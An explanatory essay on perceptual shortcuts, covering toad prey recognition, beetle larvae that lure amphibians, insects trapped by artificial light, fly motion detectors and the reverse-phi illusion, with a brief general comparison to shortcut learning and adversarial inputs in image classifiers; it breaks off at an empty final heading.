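# Perceptual shortcuts in animals and machines, and the stimuli that exploit them

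## Perceptual shortcuts and how they are exploited

A perceptual shortcut is a way of recognising something by one or two signs that usually accompany it, and it fails when those signs appear without it. Young frogs and toads pick out food mainly by its movement and then by its size. Larvae of the ground beetle *Epomis* draw them in to feed by lying still and waving their antennae and jaws. Wizen and Gasith (2011), in *An Unprecedented Role Reversal*, put 382 amphibians one at a time into a container with a larva, and every time the larva ate the amphibian. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe a computer program that detected pneumonia well in X-ray scans from the hospitals it had learned from but poorly in scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and to predict pneumonia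 using how common it was there.

### Cues, rules and shortcuts

A cue is a measurable property of a stimulus, such as its size or direction of motion, that a perceiver uses to decide what the stimulus is. A heuristic rule is a fast decision procedure that uses few cues and ignores other available information. *Heuristic decision making* (Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier, 2011) defines heuristics in human psychology similarly. Some rules use a single cue. For example, a cockroach escapes from a toad by responding to the gust of air that the toad's head makes as it strikes. This works as long as most sudden gusts come from threats. *Error management, reliability and cognitive evolution* contrasts the cockroach with the reed warbler, which uses egg size, timing and sightings of cuckoos to detect cuckoo eggs in its nest.

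Animals and machines can register a cue with a feature detector, which is a nerve cell or a unit in an artificial network that responds strongly to one kind of pattern. For example, some cells in a frog's visual system respond to small moving objects.

A shortcut is a heuristic that works in the conditions that formed it and fails when its cues no longer indicate what they used to. Whether a rule counts as a shortcut therefore depends on where one tests it. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer (2005) make a related point in *Simple heuristics and rules of thumb*, arguing that a heuristic can only be better or worse than another in a given environment and on a given measure, not good or bad in itself.

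Applying the word "shortcut" to animals takes some care. Geirhos and colleagues define a machine's shortcut by contrast with the solution people intended, and they grant that the intended solution depends on who is judging. Nobody intended a frog to detect flies rather than small moving things. The nearest substitute for intention is whether the rule leaves the frog better fed and more likely to breed. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025), a paper on image recognition, describes shortcuts as easy but non-causal rules. That description fits the hospital token, which has nothing to do with the patient's lungs, but it fits the frog's rule poorly, since a fly moves because it is alive.

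A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a rule formed and those in which it is used. As a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures laid out in the same way. But at least three rules would classify those pictures correctly, one based on shape, one on the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) and one on position, so testing on such pictures cannot show which rule a network has learned. When the experimenters broke the link between shape and position, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned position.

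### Why a crude rule can be the best one

It is tempting to see a crude rule as a makeshift that any animal would drop if it had a better brain. Often the crude rule is simply the better investment. Sherratt and O'Neill (2023), in *Signal detection models as contextual bandits*, set out the decision facing a receiver, the animal that has to respond to a stimulus and that a mimic may deceive. Let p be the chance that the cue means the real thing, b the benefit of accepting the real thing and c the cost of accepting anything else, and let rejection be worth nothing either way. Accepting pays when

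p·b > (1 − p)·c

or, rearranged, when p is greater than c/(b + c).

If a frog gains 10 units of energy from a fly (b = 10) and loses 1 on a wasted snap (c = 1), snapping gains energy on average whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%. These numbers are invented, but such a large difference between b and c is plausible. If p is 10%, snapping at a hundred small moving things gains 100 units from ten flies and loses 90 on the other ninety, so the frog gains 10 units overall despite being wrong nine times out of ten.

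The same arithmetic shows the most that better eyesight can be worth. If half of all small moving things are food, a frog that snaps at everything gains 450 units per hundred encounters, and a frog that never makes a mistake gains 500. Perfect recognition is worth 50 units at most, so if growing and running the extra eye and brain tissue takes more than that, the frog that snaps at everything does better. Vision can require a lot of energy. Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2024), in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, cite a figure of 8% for the retina's share of a blowfly's energy use. In their mathematical model of prey detecting predators, even a poor sensor can be worth having if the animal's threshold for responding favours avoiding the more harmful mistake, even when the animal makes many mistakes overall.

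For an animal deciding whether to flee, the imbalance is usually even greater. A cockroach risks death if it ignores a real threat but only a short, needless run if it flees a false one, so it should flee on very weak evidence. In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) uses this reasoning to explain why bodily defences such as pain, vomiting and anxiety so often occur when they aren't needed. When a response does little harm and a miss could be catastrophic, a well-tuned system will produce frequent false alarms.

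The inequality depends on some assumptions. It sets the value of rejection at zero, which is wrong for a frog that misses a better meal while snapping. It also needs a value for p, and Sherratt and O'Neill point out that the standard theory treats receivers as if they knew the odds from the start. That may be fair where selection has had a long, stable period to set the rule, but other receivers have to learn the odds, and they learn nothing about the stimuli they reject. When Sherratt and O'Neill asked 36 volunteers to accept or reject grey circles, with a point won or lost on each acceptance, a fixed threshold predicted the choices poorly. The best predictor was a probability of acceptance that rose smoothly with the expected payoff. The inequality therefore gives the policy with the higher expected payoff, but real receivers may only approximate it.

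Besides saving effort, simple rules can predict as well as more complex methods, or better. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer describe a rule called Take The Best for choosing between two options, such as which of two German cities is larger. It checks cues in order of reliability (does the city have a university? a football team in the top league?), stops at the first cue on which the cities differ, and ignores the rest. On a set of 83 cities with nine cues, it predicted about as well as, or better than, multiple regression, the usual statistical method for weighing all the cues together. Results were similar in 19 other real-world tasks. The more complex methods do no better because they overfit, which means that their many adjustable numbers fit both the real pattern and accidents of the sample that don't recur.

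In *Why we need biased AI*, Fabi and Hagendorff (2022) extend this argument to machines, but they overstate it by denying any trade-off between accuracy and leaving information out. They accept that a program with a closed set of categories, almost unlimited computing power and no new situations to handle would presumably gain nothing from copying human biases. Take The Best also does well mainly where the top cue outweighs all the others combined.

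A simple procedure can also be accurate. In another of Hutchinson and Gigerenzer's examples, the ant *Leptothorax albipennis* judges the size of a possible nest by wandering around it while laying a scent trail, leaving, and returning to wander again. It estimates the area from how often it crosses its old trail. In nests half the size, ants crossed their trails 1.96 times as often, close to the factor of 2 expected from geometry.

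### Three ways for a rule to fail

Everything above depends on p, and p is a fact about the surroundings. The rule carries on unchanged when p collapses.

Surroundings can change by themselves, or because people change them for their own reasons. Most flying insects keep their backs to the brightest part of their view, which has been the sky for the whole history of insect flight. In *Why flying insects gather at artificial light*, Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues (2024) filmed insects around lamps and found that they tilted their backs to the light rather than steering towards it. The tilt bent their flight into loops around the lamp or flipped them over and into the ground. When the team shone the lamp upwards onto a white sheet, making something like a small bright sky, insects flew normally beneath it.

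Many aquatic insects find water by detecting horizontally polarised light, which vibrates mostly in the horizontal plane, as light does after reflecting off a smooth dark surface. Szaz, Horvath and colleagues (2015), in *Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo*, watched masses of female mayflies leave the Danube at a lamp-lit bridge and lay their eggs on the asphalt, which polarised the lamplight much as water would.

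Biologists call this an ecological trap, in which human change separates a cue from its benefit and the animal ends up preferring the worse option. Sandoval-Granillo, Ensaldo-Cárdenas and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies*, report that natural water polarises 30% to 70% of the light it reflects, while man-made surfaces commonly polarise 80% to 99%. A road or a dark car can therefore act as a supernormal stimulus, an artificial stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural one by exaggerating a cue. Asphalt matches the cue mayflies use by coincidence. Nobody searched for a surface that would attract them or used knowledge of how they see, and the effects of such accidental matches tend to be inconsistent. When Sandoval-Granillo and colleagues set out trays with different polarising properties beside streams, pools and canals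 in western Mexico, most of the local dragonfly and damselfly species were not drawn to the trays.

Another organism can also evolve to supply the cue, as *Epomis* has. Larvae whose movements attracted more amphibians presumably ate better and left more offspring, and over many generations this natural selection is enough to produce a lure without any larva understanding how a toad sees. The luring can still look deliberate. In Wizen and Gasith's experiments, larvae made about 2.8 luring movements a minute when a caged toad was 15 cm away and 4.9 when it was 1 cm away, though the increase just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They made far fewer when the cage was empty.

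How closely such a search must be tailored to its receiver depends on the kind of deception. Rubin and Kawahara (2023), in *A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions*, distinguish deceivers that faithfully match another object from those that exploit a quirk in the receiver's senses. They suggest that a faithful match needs little tailoring to any one receiver, while exploiting a quirk needs much more. An animal that benefits from resembling another species is called a mimic, and the species it resembles is its model species.

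Wizen and Gasith suggest two possible reasons why toads have not evolved to avoid *Epomis* larvae. The first is that the larvae may be too rare for avoidance to evolve. The frog calculation shows how this could work. If half of all small moving things are food, the average snap gains 4.5 units. If being eaten loses 10,000 units, snapping at everything still brings a net gain on average as long as fewer than about one small moving thing in 2,200 is a larva. The second is that the response to small moving objects may be so strong that it interferes with any specific avoidance. Their experiments did not test either explanation.

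Finally, a person can search for an input that triggers the rule. An adversarial input is one that someone has found or optimised to make a system get it wrong. If they start from an ordinary input, the change they make to it is called a perturbation. The usual target is an image classifier, which is particularly vulnerable because of how it works.

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. It multiplies these numbers by other numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes the sums through a simple function, which in a common design turns negative sums into zero. It repeats this through a series of layers until it has one score for each possible label, then picks the label with the highest score. The weights are random at the start of training, so the answers are too. Training then goes through labelled pictures, often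 millions of them. For each one, a procedure works out which small change in every weight would raise the right label's score, and makes that change. The training includes no definition of a cow, so any pattern in the pixels that separates cows from the other categories will lower the error, including grass if the cows in the training pictures usually stand on it.

Someone with a copy of the network has all of its weights, so they can work out which pixels raise the score for a wrong label. They can also test one image after another while the network stays unchanged. No one has ever had this kind of access to a beetle. Geirhos and colleagues describe changes too small for people to see that completely change a network's answer, and an abstract pattern that standard networks label "guitar" with high certainty. Someone without the weights can still submit images and study the answers, which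 is more like testing a beetle, though much faster.

The number of failures recorded for an animal or a machine depends partly on how hard people have looked for them and how much of its inner workings they could see. Nobody can measure the strength of every connection in a frog's brain and run the same calculation on it as on a network, so a frog may seem harder to fool partly because its failures are harder to find.

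### Narrow systems and general intelligence

The X-ray program is a narrow system, built for one task. General intelligence is the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and it comes in degrees. A toad catches moving prey, avoids large moving objects and finds shelter under stones, so it is more general than the X-ray program, though no toad could do what a good radiology program does. A language model that can write software, translate and answer questions about photographs is far more general than the X-ray program.

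A system that relies on shortcuts can still handle a wide range of tasks, because each shortcut belongs to only one of its rules. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer expect the heuristics people use for different tasks to vary widely rather than be special cases of one all-purpose procedure. If they are right, a fairly general mind could consist largely of rules that someone could fool one at a time. It would then be risky to infer from a single failure that a system lacks general intelligence.

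The opposite inference, from equal performance to equal intelligence, can also be wrong. Geirhos and colleagues retell a story from the researcher Nicholas Rawlins about rats that seemed to learn a maze by distinguishing subtle shades of colour. Rats see colour poorly, and these were using the smell of the paint instead.

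## How frogs and toads recognise prey

Frogs and toads use a more elaborate rule to recognise prey than "snap at any small moving thing", though that is a useful simplification. Biologists know the rule in unusual detail because they have traced the processing behind it from the eye into the brain. In the 1950s a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recorded signals in the frog's optic nerve. From the early 1960s the neurobiologist Jörg-Peter Ewert and his coworkers moved simple shapes around toads, counted the toads' responses, and then looked for the nerve cells responsible.

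### Signals from the frog's eye

A frog's retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of its eye, has about a million receptor cells. Their signals pass through a layer of connecting cells to about half a million ganglion cells. The fibres of the ganglion cells form the optic nerve and end in the tectum, a part of the midbrain. Each ganglion cell responds to events in one patch of the scene, called its receptive field.

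Earlier physiologists had tested these cells with small spots of light and found that some fired when a spot came on, some when it went off and some at both. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues suspected that such results could be correct but misleading. A spot has an edge, a size and a curvature as well as a brightness, and a cell might be responding to any of these. So they showed the frog a wide range of things, including objects it might eat or flee from.

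They laid a leopard frog on a cork platform under a damp cloth, a position in which frogs keep still. They then opened a small flap of bone and lowered a fine electrode into the optic nerve or the tectum. They placed an aluminium dome, 14 inches (36 cm) in diameter, around the eye. To move discs, strips and other objects across the dome's grey inner surface, they attached them to small magnets and slid a larger magnet along the outside.

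Almost all the fibres fell into four groups. Contrast fibres have receptive fields about 2° across (a degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length). They fire when a sharp edge moves into the field and keep firing if it stops there. Convexity fibres respond to small dark objects with a curved or pointed outline. Moving-edge fibres, with fields of about 12°, respond to any moving edge and fire faster when it moves faster. Dimming fibres, with fields of about 15°, fire when the light falls, so a large dark object excites them most. The responses changed little when the experimenters cut the lighting to a three-hundredth of its original level.

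The convexity fibres impressed the team most. When they moved a dark square 8° wide side first through a fibre's 7° field, the fibre did not respond, but it responded well when the square moved corner first. The best stimulus was an object about half as wide as the field, and jerky movement worked better than smooth movement. If the object came in and stopped, the fibre kept firing, sometimes indefinitely. A tenth of a second of darkness stopped the firing, which did not resume when the light returned.

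The team also waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers, taken from a frog's-eye view, through the field of one of these fibres, and the fibre did not respond. When they used a magnet to move a fly-sized object across the photograph, the fibre fired strongly. When they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together, it stopped responding. The signal depends on something small moving relative to its background.

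Lettvin and colleagues wrote that they had been tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". A convexity fibre is a feature detector, and the feature is close to what a fly looks like when it lands nearby and walks about in short bursts. But the name goes further than the evidence, because the frogs were lying on cork with no chance to hunt, so the experiment could not show that firing in these fibres makes a frog snap. Angular size also cannot distinguish a 1 cm beetle at 20 cm from a 5 cm mouse at a metre, and only the beetle is a sensible meal for a small frog. Later recordings from freely moving toads showed that ganglion cells respond to an object's angular size while cells in the tectum respond to its real size, so part of prey recognition must happen after the signals leave the eye.

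### Worms and antiworms

Ewert's *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* describes experiments in which a black shape circles a common toad at constant speed against a white background. A toad that takes the shape for prey turns to face it, and has to keep turning as the shape moves. The number of turns in a given time therefore measures how strongly the shape prompts the toad to hunt. Ewert (1974) reported that a single square 2° on each side was just enough to set off a response.

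The shape can then grow in three ways. If it grows along its direction of movement, it becomes a stripe travelling lengthwise, and the toad turns more often, up to a limit. If it grows across its direction of movement, the toad turns less, and a tall stripe travelling sideways draws almost no turns. If it grows both ways, it becomes a larger square, which toads hunt up to a certain size and avoid beyond it. The laboratory nicknamed the lengthwise stripe the "worm" and the same stripe turned 90° the "antiworm".

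Toads tell the two stripes apart by each stripe's shape relative to its direction of travel. The stripes have the same area, blackness and speed, so a rule based only on size and movement could not separate them. A preference for horizontal things would not explain the difference either, because a horizontal stripe moving up or down becomes an antiworm, and toads treat it as one. Shape relative to movement is a sensible cue because beetles, woodlice, worms and millipedes all move in the direction their bodies point, and a millipede climbing a grass stem is as good to eat as one on the ground.

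When a black, worm-like stripe moves across a white background, toads snap at its front end, where a real worm's head would be. When the stripe is white and the background black, they snap at the back end and usually miss. Ewert explains this by proposing that toads aim at the place where the scene gets darker, which is the front edge of a moving black stripe but the back edge of a white one. At least in this test, toads have no separate way of finding the head. They rely on a cue that coincides with it only when the prey is darker than its surroundings.

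Toads do not need to learn to distinguish worm from antiworm. Tadpoles, which eat plants, do not make the distinction, but young toads that have just left the water do, even with no experience of catching prey. The distinction sharpens as they grow. Ewert found it clearest in the common toad and weakest in water frogs, so results from toads may not hold for every frog.

### How the brain tells them apart

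Ewert found no class of ganglion cell in the eye that responded to the various shapes in the same proportions as the whole toad, which suggests that the eye does not itself separate worms from antiworms. Certain cells in the tectum, which Ewert labels T5.2, matched the toad's behaviour much better, firing more for shapes that drew more turns.

That match could be a coincidence, so Ewert's group recorded from these cells while toads moved about freely. When a worm stripe entered a cell's receptive field at the side of the toad's view, the cell's firing rate rose, and shortly after it peaked the toad turned towards the stripe. When the stripe passed close in front, another such cell fired rapidly, the toad snapped, and the cell went silent during the snap. An antiworm produced one or two impulses, and the toad sat as if frozen. The researchers also passed a weak current into the layer of the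 tectum that holds these cells, and toads turned or snapped with no prey in view.

The tectal cells get their selectivity partly from a neighbouring region, the pretectum. It contains cells that respond best to large objects and to objects that extend across their direction of movement, and electrically stimulating it makes a toad avoid or flee when nothing is there. In Ewert's proposed circuit, one set of tectal cells excites the T5.2 cells when any moderately sized object moves, and pretectal cells inhibit them when the object is too tall. A worm produces a lot of excitation and little inhibition, while an antiworm produces both, which largely cancel out.

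The group tested this explanation by removing the inhibition. They destroyed part of the pretectum with an electric current while recording from a single T5.2 cell. Before the damage, the cell responded differently to the worm and the antiworm. Afterwards, it fired in extremely strong bursts in response to either one, and the toad hunted both. Toads with such damage treat every moving object as prey and stop fleeing from large ones.

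The lesion result is the best evidence in the series, because the cell and the animal lost the same distinction together. It does not prove every connection in the circuit, since the current destroys many types of cell at once. But it does show that toads follow the crude rule "if it moves, eat it" only after the lesion, because a healthy toad has a second process that stops it from attacking many moving things.

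The veto may not work the same way in other animals. Muto, Lal and colleagues (2017), in *Activation of the hypothalamic feeding centre upon visual prey detection*, used a laser to destroy a group of pretectal cells in four-day-old zebrafish larvae. The next day the larvae swam normally but had stopped catching prey, the opposite of what happens in toads. Semmelhack, Donovan and colleagues (2014), in *A dedicated visual pathway for prey detection in larval zebrafish*, had already found that destroying a different pretectal area markedly reduced prey capture. Muto and colleagues suggest that the toad and fish experiments may have damaged different parts of the pretectum, or that its parts have evolved different functions.

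### Would a frog starve among dead flies?

People often say that a frog surrounded by dead flies will starve because it cannot see them. The claim comes largely from Lettvin and colleagues, who wrote in their introduction that a frog "will starve to death surrounded by food if it is not moving". They neither describe nor cite an experiment in which a frog starved.

The recordings by Lettvin and colleagues count against the strong claim that a frog is blind to still objects. Contrast fibres kept firing at an edge after it stopped moving, and convexity fibres kept firing at a small object that had moved into view and stopped. They also say that a frog remembers a moving thing for as long as it stays in view and nothing distracts the frog. A fly that lands and sits still can therefore remain a target for a while. Toads detect large stationary things, since they walk around obstacles, and Ewert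 describes cells that fire for a few seconds when one is in view.

Even if a fly died before a frog or toad arrived, its image slides across the retina when the animal turns its head, along with the image of everything else in view. Toads turning their heads in this way sometimes hunt a motionless black object on a plain white background, but they ignore it on a patterned background, such as leaves and twigs. The photograph experiment suggests why. The convexity fibres gave no response when the fly-sized object and the picture of grass moved together, as the images of a dead fly and the forest floor do when a toad turns its head.

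In natural surroundings, a frog or toad will usually ignore motionless food, but it may not keep doing so until it starves. Starving takes time, and what an animal treats as food can change as it gets hungrier.

### Hunger, season and the boundary of prey

What a toad treats as prey changes with the season, the time of day and its motivation. In the mating season, a male mainly looks for females, which are between large prey and small predators in size. It then takes a stronger stimulus than usual to make him hunt or flee.

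Sometimes a toad ignores a worm stripe. When this happened during recordings by Ewert's group, the T5.2 cell fired only weakly, but it still fired more for a worm than for an antiworm. The toad could still tell the two apart, but its brain had weakened the signal. The striatum, a region of the forebrain, seems to be involved, perhaps by reducing the pretectum's inhibition. Stimulating the striatum makes an inattentive toad respond to prey, and a toad with damage there ignores prey.

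To study the effect of hunger in fish, Puvvada, Hladnik and colleagues (2026), in *The tectal melanocortin system modulates energy-dependent visual avoidance behavior in zebrafish*, compared fed, week-old larvae with larvae that had gone without food since the day before. The larvae swam above a screen showing moving dots 1° to 30° wide. Fed larvae often turned away from the smallest dots, which are about the size of their prey, and hungry larvae did so less. Both groups avoided the largest dots, as they would a predator. This is roughly what the payoff rule from the previous section predicts, since a meal is worth more to a hungry animal but being eaten is just as bad.

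The team also held larvae still in a gel and measured activity in single cells of the tectum, using a protein that glows more brightly when a cell is active. As a group, the cells responded to larger objects in fed larvae than in hungry ones. A drug that imitates one of the body's satiety signals shifted the responses of hungry larvae's cells towards larger objects, and it made hungry larvae avoid small dots about as much as fed larvae did. The cell measurements came from seven hungry and five fed fish, so the size of the shift is uncertain, though an earlier study had found a similar effect of feeding.

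Blocking the satiety signal in the tectal cells of fed larvae made the larvae avoid small objects less, as hungry ones do. But the cells responded less to small objects than before, and the larvae ate no more than other fed fish. These results don't fit the idea that hunger makes larvae eat more simply by retuning the cells to small objects. The signal seems to affect whether a larva swims away from a small object, while other parts of the brain control whether it eats.

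### A lure that fits the rule

*Epomis* beetle larvae lure amphibians by moving like prey, but the amphibians don't get a meal. Related ground beetle larvae run about on the surface, and amphibians eat them. *Epomis* larvae sit and wait, so a toad would probably find them hard to notice if they did not lure it. Wizen and Gasith describe two patterns of luring movement. In one, the larva waves its antennae up and down and from side to side. In the other, it swings an antenna and then the jaw on the same side outwards, brings both back, and repeats the movement on the other side. A larva may continue luring for a few seconds or for an hour.

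To an amphibian this is a small thing moving in short bursts against a still background, much like the stimulus that best excites a frog's convexity fibres. Wizen and Gasith did not record from the amphibians' brains, so nobody knows which cells respond to the lure. When it sees the lure, the amphibian approaches, pounces and shoots out its tongue. A marine toad takes about a tenth of a second to open its mouth and extend its tongue, but the larva is faster. It swings its head towards the attacker, clamps its double-hooked jaws onto the nearest skin, usually around the mouth or upper belly, and begins to feed.

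The 382 amphibians that died in these trials were mostly young green toads (214) and tree frogs (112), with smaller numbers of water frogs, newts and salamanders. Seven got the larva into their mouths but spat it out. One toad swallowed a larva and regurgitated it about two hours later. The larva was unharmed, and it then attached itself to the toad and ate it.

The larvae's perfect record is better evidence of their speed than of their lure. Luring occurred in 70% of the encounters, but the amphibian also died in the rest, when the two animals met by accident. To measure how much the movements contribute, someone would have to compare how often amphibians approach ordinary larvae and larvae that cannot move their antennae and jaws. The evidence that the movements are a lure comes from the tests with caged toads and from two other observations. Amphibians approached larvae that were making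 the movements, and larvae that were about to moult or had just moulted, which do not feed, did not make them.

The death rate also matters because an amphibian killed by the first *Epomis* larva it meets cannot learn to avoid others. The amphibians had grown up in the laboratory on a diet of crickets and had never met an *Epomis* larva, and none survived the encounter. In the wild, a few survive with scars after a very young larva has fed on them and dropped off, but Wizen and Gasith did not test whether these survivors become more careful.

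### What frogs learn from a bad meal

Frogs that survive a mistake can change their behaviour within minutes. In *Bombardiers and assassins*, Sugiura and Hayashi (2023) tested black-spotted pond frogs with two black and yellow insects that live alongside them in Japan. One is a bombardier beetle, which sprays irritant chemicals at about 100 °C, and the other is an assassin bug, which stabs attackers with a venomous mouthpart. The researchers gave each frog one insect and, about six minutes later, the other.

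*Mimicry between adult rove beetles and assassin bug nymphs with unequal defenses* (Sugiura and Hayashi, 2025) repeated the procedure with two smaller insects, a rove beetle with toxic blood and the young of the same assassin bug. Both are reddish-orange and black. The table gives the number of frogs that attacked each insect.

| Insect offered | Attacked when it came first | Attacked after the look-alike |
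|---|---|---|
| Adult assassin bug | 21 of 23 (91%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Bombardier beetle | 15 of 20 (75%) | 5 of 23 (22%) |
| Rove beetle | 21 of 24 (88%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |
| Young assassin bug | 22 of 24 (92%) | 17 of 24 (71%) |

At first encounter most frogs attacked, as the fixed rule would predict. Many let go as soon as their tongues touched the insect, presumably because of chemicals on its surface. After one such experience, far fewer attacked the look-alike. The severity of the experience may also matter. One of the five frogs that took a bombardier beetle into their mouths and felt the spray later attacked the assassin bug, compared with six of the ten that had only touched a beetle with their tongues. The rove beetle, which more than half of the frogs ate without trouble, had the least effect. Frogs that had met one attacked young assassin bugs somewhat less often, but ate about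 as many of them (eight of 24, against seven of 24 at first encounter).

In the 2023 experiment, all five frogs that had swallowed an assassin bug ignored the beetle that followed, but they may simply have been full. In 2025 the researchers offered a mealworm to each frog that had refused the second insect, and nearly every frog ate it. Fullness therefore cannot explain most of the refusals, but it is still unclear what the frogs had learned to avoid. A mealworm differs from a rove beetle in colour and shape, and it closely resembles Ewert's worm stripe, so it might tempt even a frog that had become wary of food in general. A harmless insect of the beetle's size and shape but a different colour would be a better test. The frogs were also wild-caught, and some may have met these insects before. Six minutes is too short to show much about how long the avoidance lasts.

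Toads provide more direct evidence that learning adds to the inborn rule. A toad that repeatedly sees the same worm-like dummy gradually stops responding, but it can start hunting again at full strength when it sees a dummy of the same size with different markings. So toads can see details that play no part in the worm and antiworm rule, and can learn to use them.

Learning can also make a toad less discriminating. Toads that regularly take food from a person's hand come to associate the hand with prey and lose much of their preference for worm-like shapes. They may then hunt things that would normally drive them away. When Ewert's group inactivated a forebrain region related to the mammalian hippocampus in toads trained this way, the toads lost what they had learned and again preferred worms to antiworms.

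## How a fly detects motion, and the patterns that reverse it

To tell a worm from an antiworm, a toad has to register which way the stripe is moving. A single light receptor can't detect the direction, because its signal is the same whether something passes from left to right or from right to left. The nervous system has to compare signals from neighbouring receptors over time. Biologists understand this comparison best in insects, where a formula with two multiplications and a subtraction describes much of it. The formula is simple enough that one can work out on paper which patterns will reverse its output.

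### A detector with two inputs

Borst, Haag and Mauss (2019), in *How fly neurons compute the direction of visual motion*, write that any circuit for detecting direction needs inputs from at least two places, a delay on one of them, and a way of combining them other than addition. If the circuit added its inputs, the total over time would be the same for both directions.

In the 1950s Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt proposed a detector that meets these requirements, after studying how a walking beetle turned in response to moving patterns. Let A(t) and B(t) be the contrast at two neighbouring points at time t. Contrast is positive where the scene is brighter than average, negative where it is darker and zero where it is average. Let τ be a short delay. The output of the Hassenstein–Reichardt detector is

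A(t − τ)·B(t) − B(t − τ)·A(t)

Suppose a bright spot with a contrast of +1 is at A at time 0 and reaches B at time τ. At time τ, the delayed signal from A and the current signal from B are both +1, so their product is +1. The other product is zero because nothing was at B at time 0 and nothing is at A now. The output is +1, which represents motion from A to B. The table gives the same calculation for three other stimuli.

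| Stimulus | A(t − τ)·B(t) | B(t − τ)·A(t) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright spot moves from A to B | (+1)(+1) = +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Dark spot moves from A to B | (−1)(−1) = +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Bright spot moves from B to A | 0 | (+1)(+1) = +1 | −1 |
| Bright spot turns dark on its way from A to B | (+1)(−1) = −1 | 0 | −1 |

A spot that changes from bright to dark as it moves produces the same output as a spot moving in the opposite direction, so a cell that receives only this output can't distinguish them. Psychologists call the effect reverse-phi, after "phi", their name for the motion people see when neighbouring lights flash in turn.

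The detector responds when the contrast at one point matches the contrast at its neighbour a moment earlier. This match is normally a good cue to motion, since few things swap light for dark as they move. But the output is a poor measure of speed because it also depends on contrast. Halving a spot's contrast cuts the output to a quarter, so a faint spot can give the same output as a bright one moving at a less suitable speed. Real circuits also spread a signal over time instead of delaying it exactly, which lets them respond to a range of speeds.

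### Flies that turn the wrong way

A fly surrounded by moving stripes turns in the same direction as the stripes. *Long-timescale anti-directional rotation in Drosophila optomotor behavior* explains how this helps an insect keep its course. If the insect slips right, the scene slides left across its eyes, and turning left to follow the scene returns the insect to its original heading.

In *Neural correlates of illusory motion perception in Drosophila*, Tuthill, Chiappe and Reiser (2011) used this response to test whether reverse-phi affects fruit flies. They glued each fly to a thin wire inside a ring of lights and compared the strokes of its left and right wings to see which way it was trying to turn. The flies turned with the motion of ordinary stripes, but against the motion when every other stripe switched between bright and dark at each step.

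To test whether flicker was confusing the flies, the team also switched the stripes' contrast between steps instead of during them. The flies then turned with the motion again. The reversal happens only when contrast and position change at the same moment, as the formula requires.

The formula also predicts that the response to ordinary stripes depends on how many stripes pass each second, so wide stripes have to move faster to have the same effect. The response to reverse-phi should instead depend on speed, whatever the width of the stripes. The flies matched both predictions, and their reverse-phi response peaked at about 30° per second for all three widths.

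The formula failed to predict one response to the reverse-phi stripes. When the stripes moved fast, the flies turned against them only briefly and then turned with them, but a simulated Hassenstein–Reichardt detector never made this switch.

Reverse-phi also contributed to the discovery of the formula. Hassenstein and Reichardt's beetles turned one way when two neighbouring bars brightened one after the other, and the opposite way when one bar brightened and the other darkened. This led the researchers to multiplication, in which changing the sign of one input reverses the sign of the result. Tuthill and colleagues note that the main alternative way of detecting motion, which compares how brightness changes over time with how it changes across space, would detect no direction in a reverse-phi pattern without substantial modification.

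### The cells behind the illusion

For about half a century, nobody knew which cells in the fly's brain did this calculation. Borst and colleagues describe how researchers identified two types, T4 and T5, using genetic tools to record from single types of cell and to switch them off. T4 cells respond to moving edges that brighten the scene, and T5 cells to those that darken it. Each type has four subtypes, which prefer upward, downward, forward and backward motion. The cells that provide their input have no preferred direction, so T4 and T5 are the first cells in the pathway that do. They are feature detectors for local motion, much as the frog's convexity fibres are for small dark objects.

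In *Neural mechanisms underlying sensitivity to reverse-phi motion in the fly*, Leonhardt, Meier and colleagues (2017) gave flies a gene that blocks signals from T4 and T5 cells when the fly is warm, then let the flies walk on a floating ball at 34 °C. Normal flies turned with ordinary stripes and against slow reverse-phi stripes. Flies with these cells silenced turned in response to neither, though they walked as fast as the others. Both kinds of turning therefore depend on T4 and T5 cells.

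If T4 cells handle only brightening and T5 cells only darkening, the formula should never combine a plus with a minus, and reverse-phi should have no effect. Leonhardt and colleagues simulated a detector with complete separation, and its output followed the true direction. When they let 10% of the unprocessed brightness signal into each channel before the separation, the detector reversed at low speeds and switched back at high speeds, as flies do. Borst and colleagues also cite recordings in which T4 and T5 cells responded to certain pairings of light and dark, which suggests that the two signals interact in the cells themselves. Biologists have not settled how much each mechanism contributes.

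The real circuit also has more parts than two inputs and a delay. A T4 or T5 cell receives signals from at least seven or eight types of cell. An earlier signal on one side of its receptive field strengthens the response to motion in the preferred direction, while an earlier signal on the other side weakens the response to motion in the opposite direction. The formula is best understood as a summary of what the circuit does under many conditions.

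T4 and T5 cells also help a fly to avoid collisions. As an object approaches, its edges spread outwards across the eye. *Shallow neural networks trained to detect collisions* describes cells called LPLC2, which have four branches that collect signals about motion in four directions. The branches are arranged so that the cell responds when edges move outwards from its centre. More than 200 of these cells connect to the giant fibres, nerve cells that trigger the escape jump. The researchers trained simple, similarly arranged networks to detect collisions and found two kinds of solution, one of which resembled the LPLC2 cells.

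According to *The Drosophila escape motor circuit shows differential vulnerability to aging*, LPLC2 and another cell type, LC4, supply 98.5% of the connections that a giant fibre receives directly from the visual part of the brain. *Local motion detectors are required for the computation of expansion flow-fields* reports that flying flies normally steer away from a growing circle, but did not react to it at all when the T4 and T5 cells, which come before LPLC2 and LC4, were silenced. A pattern that reversed the signals of T4 and T5 might therefore hide an approaching object.

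### Hiding a collision from a model of the fly

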